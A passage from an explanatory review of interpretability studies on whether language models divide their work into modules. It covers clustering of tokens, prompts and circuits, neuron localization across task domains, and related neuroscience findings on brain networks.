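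For each predicted token, Michaud and colleagues computed a gradient, which measures how much the loss (the model's prediction error) would change if each weight changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their gradients for the weights in that part should be similar, and those for unused parts should be close to zero. The researchers therefore used the angle between two gradients as a rough proxy for whether the predictions share a mechanism.

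They applied this to 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in the open Pythia family predicted correctly with a probability above 90%. Spectral clustering, the method that Li and colleagues used for SAE features, sorted the tokens into 400 groups. Many groups had a coherent theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. But in most groups the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a coherent reason.

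Clustering by gradient tends to group predictions of the same token, even if they rely on different parts of the model. A gradient depends on an error signal that starts at the predicted token and travels back through the model, so two predictions of a comma tend to have similar gradients.

Putting each token in one group also assumes that predicting it takes only one skill, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than at just one. Under their theory, several skills therefore contribute to most predictions.

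### Clustering prompts before looking for circuits

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses a similar idea to look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually average attribution scores over all of a task's prompts, which gives one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently.

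Rai and colleagues used four simple tasks:

| Task | Invented example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to | Anna |
| Entity binding | The key is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the | key |
| Addition | 20 + 30 = | 50 |
| Sequence completion | A repeated list of names that stops before the last one | The missing name |

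The experiments used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for each model left out the tasks it did badly. GPT-2 was tested on only the first and last tasks, and Qwen on all except addition.

To score a circuit, they kept its connections working and replaced the signals in all the others with those from an altered prompt that has a different answer. They then measured faithfulness:

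f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the altered prompt's answer, "full" is the intact model, and "empty" is the model with every connection replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty one and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if m is higher for the circuit than for the full model.

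The researchers first showed that a single faithful circuit can hide two mechanisms. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama, with circuits that contain 5% of the model's connections:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

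The circuit found from mixed prompts works for both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works for the other task. Only 28% of the mixed-prompt circuit's connections are in both single-task circuits, while 15% are only in the addition circuit and 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit. A circuit's high faithfulness on mixed prompts is therefore not evidence that the prompts share a mechanism.

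To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues clustered the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Pair each prompt with an altered version, for example one that asks about a box missing from the list.
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the correct answer, from the gradient and the difference in the connection's signal between the two versions.
3. Mark the strongest connections that together hold 99% of the prompt's total attribution. Each prompt then has a list of ones and zeros, about 32,000 long for GPT-2 and about a million for Llama.
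4. Compress each list to 20 numbers and apply k-means.
5. Find a separate circuit for each cluster.

They chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the clusters with that of clusters in evenly scattered artificial data.

For each model, they pooled about 1,000 prompts from several variants of each task. The method returned seven clusters for GPT-2, seven for Qwen and 11 for Llama. Every cluster contained prompts from only one task, and many contained only one variant. In GPT-2, for example, indirect-object prompts with two people, with three people, and with letters in place of names fell into separate clusters.

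In GPT-2, the circuits also differed by task. Circuits from sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequence prompts but scored near zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and the reverse was true of circuits from indirect-object clusters. When Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts into random groups of the same sizes, the resulting circuits were faithful on both tasks. The circuits matched prompt variants less well. Two clusters consisted of prompts with letters, but only one of the two resulting circuits was most faithful on such prompts.

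The number of groups depended on the clustering method. Across four methods, the gap statistic gave 6 to 12 clusters for GPT-2, 7 to 13 for Qwen, and 9 to 11 for Llama.

### Separate mechanisms or separate templates

Each task in this experiment has its own template, so an algorithm given only the words would probably sort the prompts by task just as well. The random groups do not rule out the possibility that the clusters reflect wording, because they mix templates as well as mechanisms. To control for wording, researchers would need to cluster the same prompts by that alone and compare the results.

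The way the researchers altered the prompts could also separate the tasks, even though the clustering algorithm did not use task labels. A connection scores zero if its signal is the same in both versions of a prompt, so the scores depend on what the researchers changed. These changes differed by task and sometimes by variant. The researchers replaced one name in most indirect-object prompts but two in those with three people, and for addition they substituted an unrelated sum.

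The circuits that Rai and colleagues found using the labels are better evidence for separate mechanisms. With their main attribution method, they tested single-task circuits on a different task 20 times, and 13 of the scores were below 0.30. The tasks therefore seem to rely on different connections, which is consistent with the clusters.

Variants of the same task can be used to test the form of a prompt separately from the mechanism the model uses to answer it. In Llama, clustering separated sums of two numbers exactly from sums of three. But the circuits from these two variants are interchangeable, since each scores 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums. The clusters here reflect a difference in the prompts that doesn't measurably affect which circuit works.

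Differences in wording cannot easily explain the clusters found in an entity binding task. Rai and colleagues wrote lists of eight objects in boxes and varied only which box the question was about. When they clustered only these prompts in Llama, questions about the first box formed one group and questions about the eighth formed another. The first box's circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.52 on questions about the eighth box, compared with 0.91 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit scored 0.79 on questions about the first box, compared with 0.97 for the first box's own circuit. Yet when the data from all four tasks were pooled, the two kinds of question shared a cluster. Large differences between tasks can hide a smaller difference within one task, as can also happen when researchers cluster neurons.

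Clusters do not separate prompts by every difference in form either. In Qwen, lists punctuated with commas and lists punctuated with full stops were spread equally over the same clusters.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred this well, and in seven, neither did. Clustering largely separated the variants in all seven of those pairs. The cluster circuits showed a clear boundary in four of the seven, and random groups showed one in two of them. For the other 129 pairs, clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, because the gap statistic had split these smaller datasets into too many groups. Clustering is informative when the mechanisms differ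 sharply, but a boundary between clusters is not enough to establish that the mechanisms differ.

### Clusters of tokens that depend on similar components

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, group individual tokens in context and do not start from a list of tasks. They describe each token by its susceptibilities, which measure how the loss on that token changes when the model's weights vary slightly. For a component C, such as an attention head, the susceptibility is:

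χ(C) = −Cov[φ(C), ℓ − L]

Here ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the average loss over all text, and φ(C) is the rise in average loss due to changes in C alone. Cov is the covariance over many slightly altered versions of the model. A sampling algorithm draws these versions from near the trained weights, favouring those with low loss.

Suppose a change to one attention head raises the average loss by 0.1 and the loss on a closing bracket by 0.5. Because the bracket's loss rises more than average, the change pushes its susceptibility for that head below zero. If the bracket's loss hardly changed, its susceptibility would be pushed above zero. If two tokens have similar susceptibilities for every component, the model therefore probably uses its components in similar ways to predict them.

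Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 32 components of Pythia-14M, a very small model, on 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, meaning that few of a group's links lead outside it. They found 510 clusters, which average 976 tokens each and together cover at most 64% of the data.

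The clusters often separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics. Other clusters combine different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Most clusters, like the neuron groups of Shilov and colleagues, concern small patterns in grammar, formatting or code rather than whole tasks. Taking equal numbers of tokens from each source probably helped rare patterns form clusters, such as "True" and "False" as answers to generated mathematics problems.

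Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with SAE features from a larger model, Pythia-70M. For up to 30 examples per cluster, they checked whether a feature's activation on the chosen token was in the top 10% for the surrounding 60 tokens. A feature matched a cluster if it passed this test in at least 80% of the examples. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (51%).

They then measured how often each matched feature passed the same check on examples from 20 other clusters chosen at random. Almost all of the features passed less than 5% of the time. For example, a feature that matched a cluster of opening brackets after function names passed on 93% of that cluster's examples and 4% of the others.

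This baseline shows that the matched features are selective, but it does not show how often an arbitrary group of tokens would match one of the nearly 100,000 SAE features across the three layers searched. A feature that responds to every opening bracket could match the cluster for function names and still score low on the random clusters, most of which contain other tokens. A stricter test would compare each cluster with random groups made up of the same tokens.

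Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters persist in larger models by computing susceptibilities for the same tokens in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The original clusters had conductance well below 1 in all five, while random sets of tokens had conductance of about 1. The clusters are therefore not specific to the smallest model, although clusters based only on token identity might also pass this test.

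Clustering each larger model from scratch gave between 241 and 358 clusters. The researchers suggest that noisier measurements may explain part of the drop in number. Most of the clusters' patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M, though a pattern can count as recurring even if many of the tokens in its cluster change.

Replacing the sampling algorithm with plain random noise in the weights gave only 288 clusters in Pythia-14M, and these no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The clusters therefore depend on how the weights are varied as well as on the text.

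### Why stable groups of prompts can leave neurons ungrouped

Even if the same prompts group together every time, the neurons need not. Clustering prompts uses only the distances between them, and very different patterns of neuron activity can produce the same distances. Consider two invented models with two neurons each:

| | Code prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, neuron A | 2 | 0 |
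| Model 1, neuron B | 0 | 2 |
| Model 2, neuron A | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Model 2, neuron B | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In both models, the distance between a code prompt and a mathematics prompt is 2.83, so any algorithm that uses these distances will group the prompts identically. Each neuron in model 1 responds to one task, while both neurons in model 2 respond equally strongly to both tasks, so neither is specific to code. Model 2 is a rotation of model 1, similar to the transformations that Saha and colleagues used to separate tasks.

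The same problem arises within a single model. If 50 neurons respond very differently to code and mathematics, those neurons alone can reliably separate the prompts. Thousands of other neurons may respond alike to both, and we can't use the prompt groups to assign them to either.

The susceptibility clusters show the difference between the two kinds of stability. Gordon and colleagues measured 32 components in Pythia-14M and 410 in Pythia-1.4B. Tokens formed the same groups in both models, but this doesn't show which of the 410 components correspond to any of the 32.

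To measure how much a circuit's connections recur when the type of prompt stays fixed, Rai and colleagues split the prompts of a single variant into two halves and found a circuit from each. The two circuits shared about 73% of their connections. Their intersection over union was 0.58, far above the 0.026 expected for random circuits of the same size. In the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, the circuits still shared between 46% and 65% of their connections. Grouping prompts therefore does not necessarily divide the model into separate parts, because different groups can rely on largely the same components.

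## Neurons located task by task and then compared

Clustering starts from pooled prompts, and researchers work out afterwards what each group does. Other researchers choose the tasks in advance, find the most important neurons for each one separately, and then count how many neurons the tasks share. Adding more code prompts therefore can't change the list of neurons for translation, but researchers can compare only the tasks they thought to include.

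*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used this approach and concluded that language models divide their work much as the human brain does. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) also started from named abilities, but found that the parts of a model do not correspond to categories of human skill.

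### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Neuroscientists associate language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning with different networks of brain areas. Han and colleagues assembled tasks for each domain, using pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 132 − 129 = (3) | 130 − 129 = (1) |
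| Language | 8 | The actresses (stand) | The actress (stands) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck dropped into a bath (floats) | An iron chain dropped into a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition (joyful) | Ali just lost the competition (sad) |

They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the problems it answered correctly in both versions and excluded any task where it did so less than 60% of the time. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

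They scored each neuron by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing its activation on the original version with its activation on the altered one:

a = (z(original) − z(altered)) × g

Here z is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. The gradient, g, is how fast the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one changes with z. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original version and 1 on the altered one, and g is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron with an activation of 8 on both versions scores zero.

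A neuron that is equally active on all arithmetic is therefore not counted as an arithmetic neuron. This avoids a problem with pooled activations, where two neurons can look related only because both are more active on the same task.

Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over a task's problems and took the top 0.1% of neurons, counting only those that supported the correct answer. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

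### How much the tasks share

The overlap between two lists, measured by the Jaccard index (intersection over union), averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the lists are the same length, two tasks share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains.

The 3.0% index for tasks in different domains is small, but it is about 60 times what chance would produce. Two random lists of 2,000 neurons, drawn from two million, would share about two neurons, for an index of 0.05%. Two lists of that size with an index of 3.0% share about 117.

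Random lists are a weak baseline because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers. But even if every list came from the same quarter of the model's neurons, the expected index would be only 0.2%. Some neurons probably help with many kinds of prediction, like the "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues set aside. A stricter baseline would shuffle the lists while keeping the number of tasks for which each neuron is important. Han and colleagues instead shuffled the domain labels of the tasks. This tests whether tasks share more important neurons within domains than across them, but not whether tasks from different domains share more than expected by chance.

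The overlap within domains is also modest. Two arithmetic or grammar tasks share only about a quarter of their most important neurons, so a domain can't be one fixed set of neurons that all its tasks use. Some of the difference between lists may be noise. Han and colleagues could estimate how much by splitting one task's problems into halves and comparing the two lists, but they do not report this comparison. It would also show whether the same task yields the same neurons on new prompts.

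The researchers then clustered the tasks hierarchically by their overlap and cut the resulting tree into four groups. These groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78. The researchers chose the number four, so this result doesn't show that the tasks naturally divide into four groups. The method also clusters tasks and doesn't assign each neuron to a module. The pattern of overlap was similar across models, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.70.

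### Disabling one task's neurons during another

Attribution scores are only estimates, so Han and colleagues tested the lists directly. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they changed the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did the other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

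| Domain of the disabled neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

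The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the average within-domain overlap would be 11.4% instead of 12.9%, and the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

Disabling the neurons for language, formal reasoning or physical reasoning reduced performance on that domain's tasks more than on other domains' tasks. Performance on that domain's tasks also fell more when its own neurons were disabled than when another domain's were. Both differences were statistically significant for all three domains. These results come close to the double dissociation that Saha and colleagues require of a functional module. The social domain showed the same two differences, but neither was statistically significant.

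The size of the losses depends on how the researchers disabled the neurons. In the main experiment, they gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the altered version of the problem. This keeps the activation realistic but also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. They repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with two other methods, which remove the neuron's information without adding evidence for another answer.

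| Domain | Value from the altered version | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

These losses are on other tasks in the same domain. Setting the same neurons to average values or zero lowers scores on tasks in other domains by less than one point, so the effect remains selective. But the model still solves most problems without these neurons. The main experiment therefore shows that they can steer answers within a domain, and only the smaller losses from using averages or zeros measure how much the model depends on them.

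### Thresholds, wording and a weaker model

The top 0.1% is an arbitrary cut-off, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with shorter and longer lists. The losses below are for Qwen2.5-32B and again use values from the altered version.

| Neurons per task | Overlap expected for random lists | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
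| Top 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The domains differ at every cut-off, but the difference is largest among the few most influential neurons and shrinks as the lists grow to include weaker ones. With the top 5%, the lists for tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as those for tasks in different domains. A study that includes many weaker neurons should therefore find much less separation between domains.

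Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could make them share neurons even if the reasoning differs. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Comparing prompts with a model of sentence meaning gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, and three simpler measures of vocabulary gave 0.04 to 0.36, all well below the 0.78 from clustering by neurons.

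They also used regression to test whether two tasks in the same domain share more neurons than would be expected from their wording. These tasks did share more, but the effect was 0.14 standard deviations after controlling for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after controlling for each of the simpler measures. Some of the apparent effect of domain may therefore come from shared subject matter.

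These comparisons cover the prompts but not the answers. In one emotion task, the model chooses between words such as "joyful" and "sad", and in another, between "joy" and "sadness". Neurons that favour happy words over sad ones could appear on both tasks' lists even if the model inferred the emotions differently in each.

As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right 77% of the time on the language tasks but 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains, usually because it gave the same answer to both. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Without the language tasks, neuron overlap within domains was only 1.6 times the overlap across them.

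GPT-2 received the same prompts as the larger models, so the prompts and method alone do not produce the four domains. It is less clear whether the larger models have these domains because they can solve the tasks. The scores measure each neuron's influence on a choice that GPT-2 can hardly make, so its lists of neurons for reasoning may be mostly noise. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models. An early checkpoint of one of the large models, from before it learned to solve the tasks, would be a closer comparison.

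### The choice of tasks and domains

The comparison with the brain also depends on how Han and colleagues sorted the 46 tasks into domains. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, and they assigned those tasks according to what each brain network generally does. The match between models and brains therefore rests partly on informed guesses about which brain networks the tasks use.

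The choice of tasks within each domain also matters. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and eight of those cover addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, each once in numerals and once in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same question and layout, with two worked examples before the problem. These seven make up 21 of the 36 pairs within the physical domain, so some of the overlap may come from the template. Mixing formats across domains, for example by putting social and physical problems in the same template, would separate the effect of the template from that of the domain.

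Shared neurons may also have different functions in each task, as attention heads sometimes do. Overlap shows that two tasks depend on the same neurons, but not that they involve the same computation.

### Communities that do not match human skills

Bhandari and colleagues used a more indirect method. They listed 53 cognitive skills in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They then had ChatGPT 3.5 label the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters.

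They use "module" to mean a whole weight matrix, the table of numbers a model uses for one of its multiplications. Each layer has seven, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part. To measure how important a matrix was for a dataset, they pruned the model, removing the weights that seemed to matter least for that dataset, and computed:

importance = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × share of the matrix's weights that remain

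If pruning lowers accuracy by 0.1 and 80% of a matrix remains, its importance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To link a skill with a matrix, they multiplied the matrix's importance for each dataset by the number of questions in that dataset that need the skill, then summed the results.

They then linked skills that depend on the same matrices and applied Louvain community detection. The resulting communities matched the four skill categories about as well as random groups would. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models, whatever the amount or method of pruning.

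They also grouped the matrices, combining 100 runs of Louvain to reduce the effect of its random choices. The resulting communities of matrices had significantly different mixes of skills, but these differences did not follow the four categories.

Finally, Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the communities help with learning. They matched each dataset to the community with the most similar mix of skills and fine-tuned only the matrices in that community. For comparison, they fine-tuned random sets of the same size, made by replacing each matrix with one of the same type from one or two layers away. The community's matrices changed more during training than the random set's, but the resulting model was no more accurate. Fine-tuning every matrix gave the highest accuracy.

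This is evidence against using the communities to choose where to train, but weaker evidence against specialisation. A model may be able to learn a task in many places even if it already relies on a few neurons for it. Neighbouring layers may also do similar work, which would make the random sets a hard baseline to beat.

### Why the two studies disagree

The size of the units being compared could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a weight matrix serves 10,000 neurons, and grammar depends on 100 of them and arithmetic on another 100. Pruning for either task might keep the same share of the matrix, so the matrix would look equally important for both tasks even though they share no neurons. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for different domains lie largely in the same layers, where a comparison of whole matrices would not tell them apart.

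The measures of importance also differ. When Bhandari and colleagues prune 25% of a model, the remaining 75% counts as essential, so the essential sets for any two datasets must share at least half of all the weights. Han and colleagues' main lists contain only 0.1% of neurons, and when the lists were widened to the top 5%, the contrast between domains was much weaker, though still significant. Pruning also keeps the weights required for reading English and answering multiple-choice questions. Comparing two versions of the same problem largely cancels out these shared requirements.

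A low match with the four categories may reflect poor skill labels as well as a lack of organisation in the model. If ChatGPT lists "reasoning" and "working memory" for the same questions, the two skills will have the same links to matrices, regardless of how the model works. Some of the 53 skills, such as auditory processing speed and iconic memory (a brief memory of what one has just seen), also make little sense for written questions.

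The two results are compatible if models separate some functions at the level of single neurons but mix them within each weight matrix. Applying the pruning method to Han's 46 tasks, on the same models, would test this directly.

### Units that prefer language or reasoning

An older way to locate units comes from brain imaging, where researchers find the language areas in one person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences with its responses to lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this comparison, called a localizer, to language models and selected the units that best distinguished the two kinds of text.

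AlKhamissi and colleagues identified such units in 18 models. Disabling them harmed performance on language tasks more than disabling the same number of other units. People use the brain's multiple-demand network for mathematics and other demanding problems. Disabling units selected with a localizer for this network affected mathematical reasoning in some models but not others. Results were also mixed for units selected for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs.

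In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up the reasoning results in 11 language models and five models that also accept images. To find social units, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which also involve false information but not other minds. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the most active 1% of units to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing random units or the least active ones.

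The selected units were no more necessary than the controls. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, disabling the least active units lowered performance significantly more than disabling the most active ones. Disabling units from the mathematics localizer also harmed performance on social tasks more than disabling units from the social localizer did.

This does not contradict the separation that Han and colleagues found, because the methods differ. Jamaa and colleagues used the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which mix the contributions of many hidden neurons, and selected units by activity rather than by influence on the answer. Their localizers were also narrow. The one for social reasoning used only ten stories of each kind, and the one for mathematics used only addition and subtraction.

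### When selective activation goes with necessity

A unit may be much more active on one kind of text without being necessary for it. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared these two properties in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using two sets of domains. The first set was four groups of academic subjects (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social science, and elementary science), and the second was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

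For each neuron, they computed the share of its activity that falls in each domain:

share(d) = M(d) / Σ M

M(d) is the neuron's average absolute activation in domain d, and the sum runs over the four domains. A neuron with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.6 in the first domain, while one that is equally active in all four has a share of 0.25 in each. After setting aside the 0.1% most active neurons, they disabled the 2% with the highest shares for each domain. From the resulting damage, they subtracted the damage caused by disabling the same number of random neurons.

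| | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.6 | None of 939,008 | 0.65–1.14% |
| Highest overlap between two domains' lists | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Average damage to the same domain | 12–18 points of accuracy | 1.8–3.4 nats per token |
| Average damage to other domains | 3–8 points of accuracy | −0.06 to 0.01 nats per token |

Disabling the neurons for a language or for code severely damages the model's predictions on that language or code while barely affecting its predictions on other text. In the largest model, disabling the neurons for Chinese raised the loss by 8.58 nats per token on Chinese and by almost nothing on English. Each added nat cuts the probability of the correct token to 37% of its former value.

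The result was much weaker for subjects. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage across subjects as flat, although the average loss on the same subject was up to 2.4 times the loss on others. Yet a linear classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy, so accurate prediction evidently does not require neurons that belong to one category. Yu and colleagues' main quantitative evidence for their modules was also accurate prediction of this kind.

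Separate lists are also poor evidence of separate functions. Two random lists, each with 2% of the neurons, would have an overlap of 1.0%, but most pairs of subject lists overlap by less than 0.2%. The method almost guarantees this because a neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share in one subject leaves little for the others. Low overlap between Han's lists is more informative because they use attribution scores, and a neuron can score highly on every task.

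Even the neurons selective for code contribute to other tasks. Disabling them lowered accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did. The test used only 150 problems, but the loss was large in all three models. This result fits Han and colleagues' finding that mathematics and code share important neurons. The neurons looked specific to code partly because mathematics was not among the four domains used to select them.

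A neuron can also be necessary for a domain without being selective for it. Armstrong and colleagues left out the most active 0.1% of neurons because removing them harms every domain, including Chinese and code.

LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds neurons that are more likely to be active in one language than in others. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that such methods wrongly treat neurons that are more active in a language as important for it. According to Armstrong and colleagues, when Le and Li intervened directly on the LAPE neurons, the neurons scored near zero for language-specific effects. Le and Li instead select neurons by their contribution to predictions. Disabling those neurons harmed performance in the target language and largely preserved it in the others, so Le and Li call them selective but not exclusive.

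*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also selected language neurons by attribution and tested 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but disabling the English neurons did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. The contrast between two languages can therefore be strong even if only one of them depends on a distinct set of neurons.

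Armstrong and colleagues attribute their results to the training data. Chinese, Spanish, English and code use largely different tokens, so training on one repeatedly adjusts neurons that the others seldom use. Biology and physics questions, by contrast, share most of their vocabulary and grammar. On this view, separate sets of neurons form only where parts of the training text use largely different tokens. The researchers did not vary the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

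Han and colleagues' results suggest that the rule is too strict, because their physical and social problems are both in ordinary English but still depend on partly different neurons. But they used larger models and narrower tasks than Armstrong and colleagues, and they selected neurons by influence on the answer rather than by average activity. Any of these differences could explain why only Han and colleagues found a separation within English.

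## Experiments that keep the components fixed and change the task

Clustering groups related components, and ablation tests which tasks depend on them. Neither would reveal that a model uses the same components for two tasks but changes how they affect one another. This can happen with fixed weights because a nonlinear component's response to one input can depend on its other inputs. Suppose neuron B outputs max(0, a + c), where a is neuron A's activation and c is a signal set by the instruction. If c is 0, raising a from 1 to 2 raises B's output by 1. If c is −5, the same change leaves B's output at 0. A module could therefore have the same members in every task but perform a different function in each.

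### The dispute over brain networks

Neuroscientists study a similar question and have long disagreed about how much the brain's functional network changes with what a person is doing. Functional MRI scans track blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. Researchers call two regions functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together over several minutes, although the correlation does not establish that either affects the other. Correlating every pair of regions gives the network.

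In *Intrinsic and Task-Evoked Network Architectures of the Human Brain* (2014), Cole and colleagues compared brain networks during dozens of tasks with the network at rest, when people lie in the scanner without a task. The most common connection strengths across tasks closely matched those at rest, with about 80% of their variance shared. The tasks also shared a set of small, consistent changes from rest.

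In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (2018), Gratton, Laumann and colleagues compared the effect of the task with other sources of variation. They used scans of nine people on ten days each, at rest and during four tasks involving dot patterns, words, memory and movement. For each person and task, they computed the correlations among 333 regions, then measured how similar the resulting networks were. The table converts their averages to ordinary correlations.

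| Networks compared | Approximate similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people, different tasks | 0.51 |
| Different people, same task | 0.54 |
| Same person, different tasks or sessions | 0.79 |
| Same person, same task | 0.87 |

A person's network thus changes with the task, but networks differ much more between people. Most of the change also varies from person to person. Gratton and colleagues removed the average response to each task before computing the correlations, so shared task preferences, which can distort pooled data, do not explain the result.

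Subtracting each person's resting network removed a stable part that had masked much of the change between tasks. The similarity between people fell by 86%. The similarity specific to a person and task largely remained, and was then about as large as the similarity specific to a person.

*There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual* (2020), by Salehi and colleagues, emphasises change instead. They scanned one person in 30 sessions, each with six tasks and two periods of rest. For each scan, an algorithm redrew the borders of 268 regions by assigning every small block of tissue to the region whose activity it most resembled. They randomly split the maps for each condition in half, combined each half by majority vote, and compared the combined maps.

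Maps from the same condition were significantly more alike than maps from different conditions. The sizes of the regions alone predicted a new scan's condition with an average accuracy of 71%, compared with about 12.5% for guessing among eight conditions. The borders still moved when the researchers used 5,102 smaller regions.

Salehi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the dataset that Gratton and colleagues had used and got similar results, so the disagreement isn't due to different data. The two findings are compatible because a small change in correlation can move a border. Suppose a block of tissue correlates at 0.50 with one region and 0.48 with its neighbour during one task, and at 0.48 and 0.50 during another. Each correlation has changed by only 0.02, which would hardly affect the similarity of the whole network, but the block now belongs to a different region. Small changes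 are also enough to predict the task, as long as they are consistent.

*Structure–function relationships across scales*, a 2026 review of brain atlases, mentions the related criticism that a small change in one region could lead to large-scale reconfiguration. Clusters with many neurons near their boundaries have the same weakness.

*Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* found that each person's map of the brain's hearing areas was partly stable between rest and task. A person's task map overlapped more with their own resting map than with other people's task maps. But in nearly every comparison, two resting maps from the same person overlapped more than that person's resting and task maps did.

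Small changes in functional connectivity may still affect what the brain does. *The Functional Relevance of Task-State Functional Connectivity* tested how well connections predict brain activity during a task. Connections measured during other tasks predicted it better than resting connections alone.

Changing the task can also affect activity and connections differently. Gratton and colleagues found that the pattern of active regions depended much more on the task than the network of correlations did. In *Similarity in evoked responses does not imply similarity in macroscopic network states*, Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024) compared both patterns in a large sample of healthy people and concluded that two tasks can activate similar regions without putting the network in a similar state. Measuring average activity therefore can't replace measuring how components vary together.

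### Two questions about the same facts

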